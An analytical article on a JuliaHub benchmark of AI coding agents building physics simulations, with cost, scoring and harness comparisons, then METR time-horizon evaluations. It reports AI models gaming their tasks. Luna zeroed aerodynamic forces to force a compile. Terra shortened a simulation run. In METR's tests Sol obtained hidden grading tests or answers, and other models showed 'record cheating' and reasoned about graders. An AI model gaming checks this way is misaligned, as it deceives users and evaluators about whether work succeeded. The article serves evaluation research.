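All four models used the same version of the Dyad agent, with xhigh reasoning effort, a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens and a token budget of 128,000. JuliaHub doesn't explain what the budget covers, but it was probably a limit on each response. It can't have been a limit on a whole trial, because one Fable 5 trial cost $56.74, and 128,000 tokens would cost only $6.40 at Fable 5's prices even if all of them were output.

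Claude and GPT models may not do the same amount of work at the xhigh setting. Artificial Analysis used max for its main results, so JuliaHub's costs are not directly comparable with them. JuliaHub also doesn't report whether Fable 5's classifiers flagged any requests, which they can do by mistake during ordinary coding.

Each of the four models made three attempts at each of the first four problems and one at the fifth, for 13 trials per model and 52 in all. The trials cost just under $206 in total, including about $125 for Fable 5.

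| Model | Weighted score | Successes on problems 1–4 | Score on problem 5 | Cost per trial | Minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.889 | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | $9.60 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.814 | 11 of 12 | 0.66 | $1.74 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.786 | 11 of 12 | 0.59 | $1.25 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.727 | 11 of 12 | 0.38 | $3.26 | 25.0 |

Each GPT model failed one problem: Luna failed problem 2, Sol problem 3 and Terra problem 4. No model fully solved problem 5, a simulation of the HL-20, a small crewed spacecraft that NASA designed to glide back to Earth.

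### Why Luna cost more than Sol

Luna's tokens cost a fifth as much as Sol's, but its trials cost almost twice as much on average. If both models had the same mix of input, output and cached tokens, Luna must have used more than nine times as many tokens as Sol.

Most of the extra cost came from one trial. Subtracting problem 5 from each model's total gives its average on the other four problems.

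| Model | Average cost, problems 1–4 | Cost, problem 5 | Average minutes, problems 1–4 | Minutes, problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5.67 | $56.74 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.14 | $8.87 | 12 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.85 | $6.08 | 10 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.51 | $24.28 | 16 | 138 |

Luna cost $15.41 more than Sol on problem 5, which is over three-quarters of the difference between their total bills. It worked for more than two hours and made 544 tool calls, many of them while stuck on a single compile error.

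Resending the history at every step makes long sessions disproportionately expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives a total of about 5 million input tokens over 100 steps and about 125 million over 500, which is 25 times as much input for five times as many steps. Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of steps.

Luna also cost about a third more than Sol on the easier problems, so its trouble on problem 5 doesn't fully explain its higher cost. But on the Intelligence Index, Luna cost only a fifth as much as Sol. A cheap model saves money on tasks it can do easily, but the savings can disappear when it needs repeated attempts.

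Fable 5 cost 5.5 times as much as Sol per trial. Its higher prices explain a factor of two at most, so it must also have used roughly three times as many tokens. The difference in time was much smaller. Fable 5 and Sol each took about 12 minutes on the first four problems, and Fable 5's average was longer nearly entirely because it spent an extra half hour on problem 5.

JuliaHub concludes that Sol offers "the most physics per dollar", but Terra scored more points per dollar, 0.63 to Sol's 0.47. Sol costs 49 cents more per trial than Terra and scores 0.028 higher. An engineer would probably pay 49 cents for any real improvement, but a 0.028-point difference could easily be luck.

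### Working out the weights

JuliaHub gave harder problems more weight in the overall score but didn't publish the weights. The published scores are enough to recover them.

Call the weights *w*₁ to *w*₅. They add up to 1, so a model that solved everything would score 1. Fable 5 lost points only on problem 5, where it fell 0.31 short of a perfect score:

1 − 0.31*w*₅ = 0.889, so *w*₅ ≈ 0.36

Sol fell 0.34 short on problem 5 and failed one of its three trials on problem 3:

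1 − 0.34*w*₅ − ⅓*w*₃ = 0.814, so *w*₃ ≈ 0.19

Terra's results give the weight of problem 4 in the same way, and Luna's give the weight of problem 2. The remaining weight belongs to problem 1. The study doesn't match the subjects of the first four problems to their numbers, but its accounts of where each model failed show which subject goes with which number.

| Problem | Subject | Weight | Loss from one failed trial |
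|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a material responds to compression | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | A system whose variables must satisfy constraints | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | A particle moving at close to the speed of light | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | A simplified model of a system near its steady state | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 5 | The HL-20 spacecraft | 0.36 | – |

Because JuliaHub rounded its scores, the weights could be off by about 0.01, or a little more for problem 1. The weights rise with difficulty, as JuliaHub says they should.

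Fable 5 led Sol by 0.075. About six-sevenths of that lead came from one failed Sol trial on problem 3, which lowered Sol's score by 0.064 (a third of 0.193). The difference on problem 5 accounts for the other 0.011 (0.03 × 0.358). If the failed trial had succeeded, Sol would have scored 0.878 to Fable 5's 0.889.

### Whether the result was "not close"

JuliaHub writes that on demonstrated capability "the answer is not close". Fable 5 came first or tied for first on all five problems, so it would lead however JuliaHub weighted them.

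The small number of trials is a bigger limitation. On the first four problems, Fable 5 succeeded in all 12 trials and Sol in 11 of 12. If two models are equally reliable and exactly one of their 24 trials fails, the failure is equally likely to come from either model. A model with a long-run success rate of 11 in 12 would succeed in all 12 trials about 35% of the time.

Twelve trials per model are too few to measure success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 74% to 100% for Fable 5 and 62% to almost 100% for Sol. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat the trials as independent, and three attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. JuliaHub would need well over a hundred trials of each model to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 92% one.

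Pooling the GPT models' results still gives only weak evidence that they fail more often than Fable 5. They failed three of 36 trials, and Fable 5 failed none of 12. If those three failures had fallen at random among all 48 trials, there would be about a 41% chance that none were in Fable 5's trials.

Problem 5 carries more than a third of the weight, and each model tried it only once. One attempt each can't show whether Fable 5, at 0.69, is really better than Sol, at 0.66, or whether a second attempt would reverse their order. Two more attempts by every model would have cost about $190 at the same rates. Luna's 0.38 is far enough behind to suggest a real weakness, though it also comes from a single run.

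The study is therefore strong evidence that Fable 5 costs more than Sol, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate. Fable 5 may still be worth the money. On the first four problems, it cost $4.53 more per trial than Sol and had one fewer failure in 12 trials. If that difference in reliability is real, each failure avoided cost about $54. An undetected error in the model of an aircraft or a chemical plant could easily cost more.

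Engineers could also run Sol several times and compare the results. Three Sol runs cost about $3.42 on the first four problems, less than one Fable 5 run. On each of those problems, all three GPT models got at least two of three trials right, so the trajectory that two runs agreed on would have been correct. This works when errors are occasional, but not if a model misreads the problem the same way every time.

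### The same model in Dyad and in Claude Code

JuliaHub also reports a second experiment, in which it ran one unnamed "frontier model" on the same sealed problems in two harnesses, the Dyad agent and Claude Code. Claude Code had the same specially written documentation and a tool for compiling Dyad files.

| Harness | Weighted score | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dyad agent | 0.899 | $4.20 |
| Claude Code | 0.533 | $4.65 |

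The 0.366 gap is more than twice the 0.162 gap between Fable 5 and Luna. JuliaHub concludes that the harness matters more than the model.

JuliaHub left out the number of trials, the effort setting and nearly all the scores on individual problems. It promised a separate write-up, which doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of August.

The 0.899 is odd because it's higher than Fable 5's score in the main study, and the run cost less than half as much. If JuliaHub used the same scoring weights in both experiments, the unnamed model must have scored at least 0.72 on problem 5, where Fable 5's 0.69 was supposedly the best result. The model ran in Claude Code, so it was probably a Claude model. Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate because it was the Dyad agent's default model in June.

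If the model was Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model matched Fable 5 in the same harness. If it was Fable 5 at a lower effort setting, customers can cut the cost by more than half without losing accuracy. Either way, JuliaHub's advice to buy Fable 5 when correctness matters most looks less convincing, at least for the xhigh setting it tested. However, the two experiments may have used different versions of the agent, and a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

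### Does the harness matter more than the model?

The experiment makes it likely that the Dyad agent is better than Claude Code at writing Dyad models. The gap of 0.366 is large, and a lack of resources probably didn't cause it. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that Claude Code and Codex might not have had enough tokens in METR's test. But in JuliaHub's experiment, Claude Code spent slightly more than the Dyad agent.

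JuliaHub's explanation is also plausible. Its agent includes physics checks in its process, while Claude Code lets the model decide whether to check. Small changes to an agent's tools can have large effects. JuliaHub gives an example from Julia's package manager, which needs a long identification code for every package. Coding agents used to invent these codes and succeeded about 10% of the time. After the developers changed the error message to show the correct code, agents succeeded more than 99% of the time, with no change to the language model.

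But about half of the 0.366 gap may come from one problem. Claude Code scored zero in every trial on problem 3, the relativistic particle, which has a weight of 0.19. This estimate assumes that the Dyad agent passed all its trials on that problem, as its high overall score suggests.

JuliaHub may also have improved its agent using these problems. It took all five from its internal tests, and JuliaCon's *DyadAgentBench* (2026), the summary of a JuliaHub engineer's conference talk, says the company uses its testing system to guide improvements to the agent. If the five problems were part of that process, the Dyad agent had an advantage over Claude Code. To rule this out, JuliaHub would need to compare the harnesses on problems its engineers had never used.

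The gaps of 0.366 between harnesses and 0.162 between models also depend on what JuliaHub chose to include. It tested four recent models from two leading companies, which should all be fairly good, but compared a specialized harness with a general one. A much weaker model would have widened the gap between models, and a second engineering harness might have narrowed the gap between harnesses. Two-thirds of the 0.162 comes from Luna's single run on problem 5, so a luckier run would have made the choice of model look even less important.

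Evidence from other fields is mixed:

- Sun and colleagues' results on Agents' Last Exam count against JuliaHub's claim, since the model mattered about three times as much as the harness there.
- Guanlan Dai tested one model on programming tasks in nine harnesses in September and found pass rates from 50% to 67%. With 360 runs in total, or about 40 per harness, chance could account for much of that spread.
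- D.U.H.'s *Does a universal harness move the needle?* found that the model mattered more than ten times as much as the harness. It used only one task, with AI judges, but it comes from the developers of a harness, who had little reason to play down the importance of harnesses.

The effect on cost is clearer. In Dai's test, the cost per success ranged from $1.05 to $18.34. On one difficult task, the Pi harness fixed the problem in 90 turns for $2.50, while Claude Code fixed it with the same model in 381 turns for $64.36.

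## JuliaHub's test: how the models worked

JuliaHub also reviewed the transcripts of its 52 trials to see how each model worked. Fable 5 made the fewest tool calls and used the largest share of them for working out and testing the physics. Each GPT-5.6 model failed one trial on the first four problems, and in each case the model had checked its own work but missed the mistake.

### Counting the tool calls

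JuliaHub sorted each tool call by what the agent was doing: reading the problem and navigating the files, deriving or testing the physics, editing the model, compiling it, or searching for something to copy. It then averaged the results for each AI model.

| Model | Calls per trial | Reading | Deriving and testing | Editing | Compiling | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 28 | 38% | 39% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
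| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 49% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41 | 50% | 28% | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59 | 56% | 27% | 9% | 7% | 1% |

Testing made up a higher share of Fable 5's calls, at 39%, mainly because it made only about 11 reading calls per trial, compared with 16 for Sol, about 20 for Terra and 33 for Luna. It also made about 11 testing calls per trial, the same as Terra and fewer than Luna's 16.

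The number of calls is a poor measure of how much work a model did. Fable 5 made fewer calls than Sol but used roughly three times as many tokens per trial. It may have written longer scripts or thought longer between calls.

Classifying tool calls takes judgment because a tool's name doesn't always show what a call did. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their behavior, points out that a single type of command can read a file, change it or run a test. JuliaHub didn't publish its rules for classifying the calls.

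JuliaHub's description of Terra as a model that economizes depends on measuring work by time. According to JuliaHub, Terra spent the smallest share of time on deriving and testing and the largest on editing. By number of calls, however, Terra's share of deriving and testing is slightly higher than Sol's or Luna's.

### Sol's mistake about velocity

Sol's failed trial was on problem 3, which involves a particle moving fast enough for relativity to matter. Sol confused two kinds of velocity.

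Ordinary velocity, *v*, is the distance a particle covers per second on an observer's clock. The corresponding component of its four-velocity, *u*, is the distance it covers per second on its own clock, which runs more slowly. For a particle moving along the z-axis, with speeds given as fractions of the speed of light, the two are related by

*u* = γ*v*, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²)

Multiplying *u* by the particle's mass gives its momentum.

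The task fixed the z-component of the initial four-velocity at −0.62, where the minus sign only gives the direction. Sol treated −0.62 as the ordinary velocity, which gives

γ = 1/√(1 − 0.62²) = 1/√0.6156 ≈ 1.27

*u* ≈ 1.27 × (−0.62) ≈ −0.79

The particle therefore started with 27% too much momentum along the z-axis, the figure JuliaHub reports. The calculation assumes that the particle had no sideways motion at the start. Any sideways motion would have made the excess larger.

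Sol checked its starting values against the mass-shell condition, which says that the square of the four-velocity's time component, γ, minus the square of *u* must equal 1. Both the correct values and Sol's values satisfy this condition.

| Starting value | As the task specified | In Sol's failed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Four-velocity along z (*u*) | −0.62 | −0.79 |
| Ordinary velocity along z (*v*) | −0.53 | −0.62 |
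| Time component (γ) | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| γ² − *u*² | 1 | 1 |

The condition holds at every speed a particle can have, so checking it couldn't show that Sol had used the wrong speed. Sol also confirmed that the ordinary velocity was −0.62, but this only repeated its misreading. Sol could have found the mistake by comparing its starting value of *u* with the number in the task.

In one of its trials on the same problem, Fable 5 instead checked its work by writing a second, independent version of its field equations and comparing the two at 200 random points. To test whether the comparison would catch a sign error, it reversed the sign of one field component, and the mismatch rose from 0.066 to 2.0. It also varied the solver's error tolerance by a factor of 1,000 and checked how far the mass-shell value drifted before settling on a tolerance.

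None of these tests would have caught Sol's mistake, because they don't check the starting velocity. Fable 5 avoided the mistake by reading the number correctly and calculating the time component from it.

### Terra's shortened run and Luna's 22 checks

Terra's failed trial was on problem 4, which requires a linear approximation of a system near its steady state. Terra derived the right equations but changed the simulation's end time from 5.0 to 3.0. After 3.0, its result drifted 1.34% from the reference, which was enough to fail the trial.

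Terra was the only model to test its simplified version against the full nonlinear system, which is a good independent check. But it ran both versions only to 3.0, so although they agreed up to that point, the comparison did not cover the missing period after it.

Luna failed a trial on problem 2, in which the variables have to satisfy a set of constraints. Its answer was about 30% off. Luna had run 22 checks, more than any model in any other trial, but each compared its equations with themselves.

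JuliaHub cites the 68 tool calls in this trial as a sign that Luna kept repeating itself instead of investigating. That number was high for Luna only if its average of 59 calls per trial includes the 544 it made on the HL-20 spacecraft in problem 5, in which case it averaged about 19 on the other problems. If the average leaves out the HL-20, 68 was close to normal. JuliaHub reports that edits made up 9% of Luna's calls, but if the average includes the HL-20, Luna's 225 edits on that problem alone were 29% of all its calls. This suggests that JuliaHub either left the HL-20 out or averaged the percentages of each trial.

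An engineer could fix Terra's failure by correcting one setting and Sol's by correcting one starting value, but Luna's solution was wrong in a way that might take much longer to find. The pass-or-fail grading counted each failure as one failed trial.

### Why a model's own checks can miss its mistakes

Sol's mass-shell check and Luna's 22 checks could detect a faulty calculation but not a faulty assumption. For example, if an engineer enters a spring's stiffness as 100 newtons per meter when it should be 130, a test of whether the simulated spring conserves energy will still pass, because the energy formula uses the same wrong number.

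In software research, an oracle is a source of correct answers for a test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that a language model can write its own oracle, but the oracle may be wrong. The danger is greatest when one model writes both the program and the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) argues that the model is then likely to make the same assumptions in both, so a mistake in the code reappears in the test and goes undetected.

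A better check uses information that doesn't depend on how the model read the problem. On problem 1, Sol compared its formula with the independent definition of the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, and the two agreed to within about four parts in a trillion. JuliaHub counts this as one of only two independent checks that any model made on that problem.

Luna passed all three trials of problem 1 without making an independent check, while Terra made one on problem 4 and failed. With so few trials, JuliaHub's results don't establish that better checking led to better scores.

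*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary programming, based on 5,000 runs by six language models. Telling the models to write more or fewer tests changed the number of problems they solved by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2, one of the six, rarely wrote new test files but solved nearly as many problems as the best model. Many of the tests the models wrote mainly printed values instead of checking them against a condition.

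### Building the HL-20

The HL-20 is a lifting body, a craft that gets its lift from the shape of its body rather than from wings. NASA designed it to carry up to ten people and very little cargo, and to reach orbit on a rocket or in the Space Shuttle, according to *Preliminary Subsonic Aerodynamic Model for Simulation Studies of the HL-20 Lifting Body* (Jackson and Cruz, 1992).

The HL-20 suits a test like JuliaHub's because NASA documented it thoroughly. *Real-time simulation model of the HL-20 lifting body* (Jackson, Cruz and Ragsdale, 1992) gives the vehicle's data, control laws and check cases, so that other engineers could build and validate an equivalent simulation.

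JuliaHub's *HL-20 Engineering Spec*, written for an easier public version of the exercise, sets out what such a simulation has to do at each moment:

1. Look up the air density and the speed of sound at the current altitude.
2. Calculate the angle at which the air meets the vehicle.
3. Use that angle, the speed and the positions of the control surfaces to find the aerodynamic coefficients.
4. Convert the coefficients into forces and torques, and calculate how these change the vehicle's motion.
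5. Pass the new motion to the control laws, whose commands a "mixer" divides among seven movable surfaces.

The models in the July test had to work from two NASA memos and roughly 170 aerodynamic tables. In the public version, JuliaHub provides a ready-made aerodynamic part and replaces the NASA documents with a summary.

| Model | Minutes | Cost | Deriving and testing calls | Edits | Compilations | Score |
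|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63 | $56.74 | 73 | 20 | 6 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $8.87 | 44 | 33 | 7 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38 | $6.08 | 107 | 36 | 17 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 138 | $24.28 | 101 | 225 | 74 | 0.38 |

Fable 5 spent the first third of its run reading. When one constant in a memo was ambiguous, it turned the PDF pages into images to settle the question. It then wrote 16 files, which compiled on the first attempt, and ran all eight test scenarios. Finally, it tested the model against every outside reference it could find.

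Sol extracted the text of both memos within three minutes. It wrote a program to read the aerodynamic tables and tested it on 24 check cases that NASA included in the data file. All 24 passed by minute 27. But Sol never checked a complete flight. In one of its scenarios the vehicle ended up below sea level in a 48-degree dive, and Sol concluded that "the rudder's behavior seems correct".

Terra tried only once to extract the memos and failed after three and a half minutes. It therefore had to invent the mixer, guessing the settings from the tables that described the test scenarios. It ran the full flight four times but checked only whether the program finished without an error. Its log showed one control surface settling 11 degrees from the specified position. Terra made more deriving and testing calls on this problem than any other model, so a high count in that category doesn't mean a model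 tested its work well.

Luna spent 80 minutes on a single compile error, which it hit 23 times. It got the program to compile by setting the vertical aerodynamic force and the pitching torque to zero, so the vehicle falls without rotating. Luna ran each scenario for only a tenth of a second, too short for the missing rotation to be noticeable.

### The eight sub-tests

JuliaHub graded the finished vehicles on eight scenarios. A vehicle is in trim when the forces on it balance, so that it flies steadily.

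| Sub-test | Weight | Fable 5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity only | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aerodynamic sweep | 15% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subsonic flight | 10% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Trim | 15% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 15% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Dutch roll | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
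| Full flight | 20% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Fable 5 and Sol have identical scores on seven of the eight and differ only on full flight, a ten-second run with the control system working. Fable 5 scored 0.15 higher there, and since full flight has a 20% weight, that accounts for its entire 0.03 lead on the problem. Fable 5 cost $47.87 more and took twice as long.

JuliaHub didn't explain how it calculated the scores, but most are close to multiples of one-thirteenth. In the public version, 13 numbers describe the vehicle's motion: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation. That version's grader compares such numbers with those from a reference simulation. If the July grader gave equal credit for each number, Fable 5 matched the reference on 12 of the 13 in full flight and Sol matched it on 10.

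Scoring of this kind would give credit for numbers that almost any simulation would get right. When a symmetrical vehicle flies straight ahead, six of the 13 numbers stay at zero: sideways position, sideways velocity, roll rate, yaw rate and two of the four orientation numbers. Six-thirteenths rounds to 0.46, which was Terra's score for full flight, so Terra may have gotten only those six numbers right. This could also explain how Luna scored 0.61, higher than Terra, with a vehicle that can't rotate.

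### Why every model scored zero on dutch roll

In a Dutch roll, an aircraft's nose swings from side to side while the aircraft rolls back and forth, with the two motions out of step. As the nose swings, air strikes the aircraft at a sideways angle and makes it roll, which in turn changes the angle. A simulation needs the right strength and direction for each effect, and one wrong sign can make a motion grow when it should die out.

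JuliaHub attributes the models' poor results to the lack of an outside reference. Fable 5 had or shared the top score wherever a reference existed, and failed like the others where none did. The public version of the exercise fits this explanation. According to JuliaHub's *HL-20 Lifting Body*, the full-flight scenario reproduces a published NASA maneuver in which the pilot briefly pulls back the stick. This maneuver mostly tests up-and-down motion, and none of the five public scenarios is a dutch roll.

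The scoring may have made the result look worse. The six numbers that stay at zero in straight flight all change during a dutch roll, so a model would no longer score points on them automatically. On the other sub-tests, those points could have hidden errors in the sideways dynamics.

NASA's data are also weaker for sideways motion. Jackson and Cruz couldn't fit a smooth function to the wind-tunnel measurements of the yawing moment, the torque that turns the nose left or right, so they set its values by engineering judgment. They took the effects of the vehicle's rotation from prediction software. The reference simulation presumably used the same tables, so these weaknesses wouldn't make a faithful copy fail. But if two simulations fill in the gaps in an irregular table differently, their results could diverge.

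The reference or the instructions may also have been at fault. In the public version, the grader compares each attempt with JuliaHub's own simulation, not with NASA's published flight data. If the July test worked the same way and its reference included a choice that the instructions didn't mention, no model could have matched it. The aerodynamic sweep gives some reason to suspect this, because all four models scored exactly 0.50 on it, including Sol, which had passed all 24 of NASA's check cases.

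JuliaHub could distinguish between these explanations by asking an aerospace engineer to build the vehicle from the same instructions and grading the result. If the engineer also got zero on dutch roll, the test would probably be at fault. Removing dutch roll would raise every model's score by a ninth and leave the order unchanged.

### Do the models have fixed working styles?

JuliaHub says each model has a temperament: Fable 5 tries to prove itself wrong, Sol specifies more than the task asks, Terra economizes and Luna repeats itself. JuliaHub's staff designed the test, chose which trials to describe and wrote the descriptions knowing which model had done what. They took their examples from the problems on which each model was "tested hardest", where its behavior may not have been typical. It would be fairer to have outsiders read randomly selected transcripts with the models' names removed.

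The failed trials are weak evidence of the models' habits. Sol misread the starting velocity in one trial but got the right result in its other two on the same problem. Terra and Luna also passed two of three trials on each problem where they had a failure. A mistake made once in three attempts could reflect a general tendency or be an isolated slip.

Each HL-20 account is based on a single run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, found large differences between runs of the same model on the same task. On one task, a model stalled partway through its first run and earned 19 of 28 points in its second. The differences were greatest on complex tasks, where an early divergence affects everything that follows. Terra's failure to extract the NASA memos could be one such divergence. If Terra had extracted them on a second attempt, it might not have needed to invent the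 mixer, and JuliaHub might have described the model differently.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that if scores typically vary by 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Scores on a single task like the HL-20 probably vary more, because they aren't averaged with scores on other tasks, so even nine runs each might not be enough to tell whether Fable 5 or Sol is better at it.

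Still, agents differ in recognizable ways. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports identifying coding agents from records of their actions nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, studied 143,209 runs and could often match an agent's behavior across projects and programming languages. So JuliaHub's idea of a working style is reasonable, but 13 trials per model are too few to describe one with confidence.

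But Badertdinov and Golubev also found that the harness and the reasoning effort change how much an agent searches, edits and tests. JuliaHub used one harness and one effort setting, so its profiles describe each model only in the Dyad agent at xhigh effort. At least one difference reverses elsewhere, since Fable 5 made fewer tool calls than Sol in JuliaHub's test but took more steps on the coding test DeepSWE.

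## METR's time-horizon estimate and the Epoch index

The nonprofit METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into a single index. Neither measure establishes whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 is more capable. METR couldn't get a reliable figure for Sol because the model cheated so often, and METR doesn't seem to have published one for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. The two models are 1.4 points apart on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error.

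### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

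*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%), and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the results. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

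Real results are less regular. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much professional work. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

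### Three estimates for Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, the day the restricted preview began. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information that the task was meant to hide, such as the grading tests or the expected answer.

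METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The way METR counts cheating attempts can greatly change its estimate. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 20, fails honestly in 10 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating attempts count as failures, which is the standard method, 67% if METR drops them, and 83% if they count as successes. The horizon would be below 16 hours by the standard method and above 16 hours by the other two. METR has few tasks longer than that to show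 where the success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate can become very large.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded from these that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR also judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

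### Which estimate is closest?

The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a customer, who gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success, however, gives Sol credit for work it didn't do.

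Dropping the cheating attempts treats them as if Sol would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest, which is probably too generous. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents from several companies routinely deceived users or overstepped their instructions when a task was hard. If Sol also cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts would be easier than average. Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

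Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR misses counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might see a different rate.

Fable 5 has the same problem. The security company Endor Labs (2026) reported "record cheating" by Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic also noticed that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, reasoned about graders more during training than earlier models did. The reports don't establish which model cheats more, because METR and Endor Labs used different tasks.

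METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents from its own use of the model. If a future model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its cheating.

### METR's access and independence

OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which helps detect cheating. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex and answered a questionnaire about risks.

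In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said it understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. The post reports a record cheating rate and attempts to conceal misbehavior, so OpenAI evidently didn't remove everything unflattering. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

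Anthropic has had similar influence over what METR publishes. In November, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR did that work under an unpaid agreement.

### What METR found for Anthropic's models

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the result to its website in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

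METR ran an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's ability, but didn't attempt a full measurement. Anthropic's system card quotes the results. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It also misread some detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR could not find an upper limit with these tasks, but thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

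A time horizon for Fable 5 itself would be hard to interpret. The model's classifiers would probably flag many of the cybersecurity tasks, so METR would partly be measuring refusals or the performance of Claude Opus 4.8. Another classifier targets work on developing frontier language models and could affect a few of the machine learning tasks.

### Why the horizons don't rank Sol and Fable 5

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes Sol's 11.3-hour time horizon as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and less impressive than Mythos. The central estimates fall in that order, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

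| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

These intervals are wide mainly because METR has too few long tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026), and tasks in the same family are likely to be similar. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the suite is also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve most of it. A few results on the longest tasks can therefore change a model's horizon by many hours.

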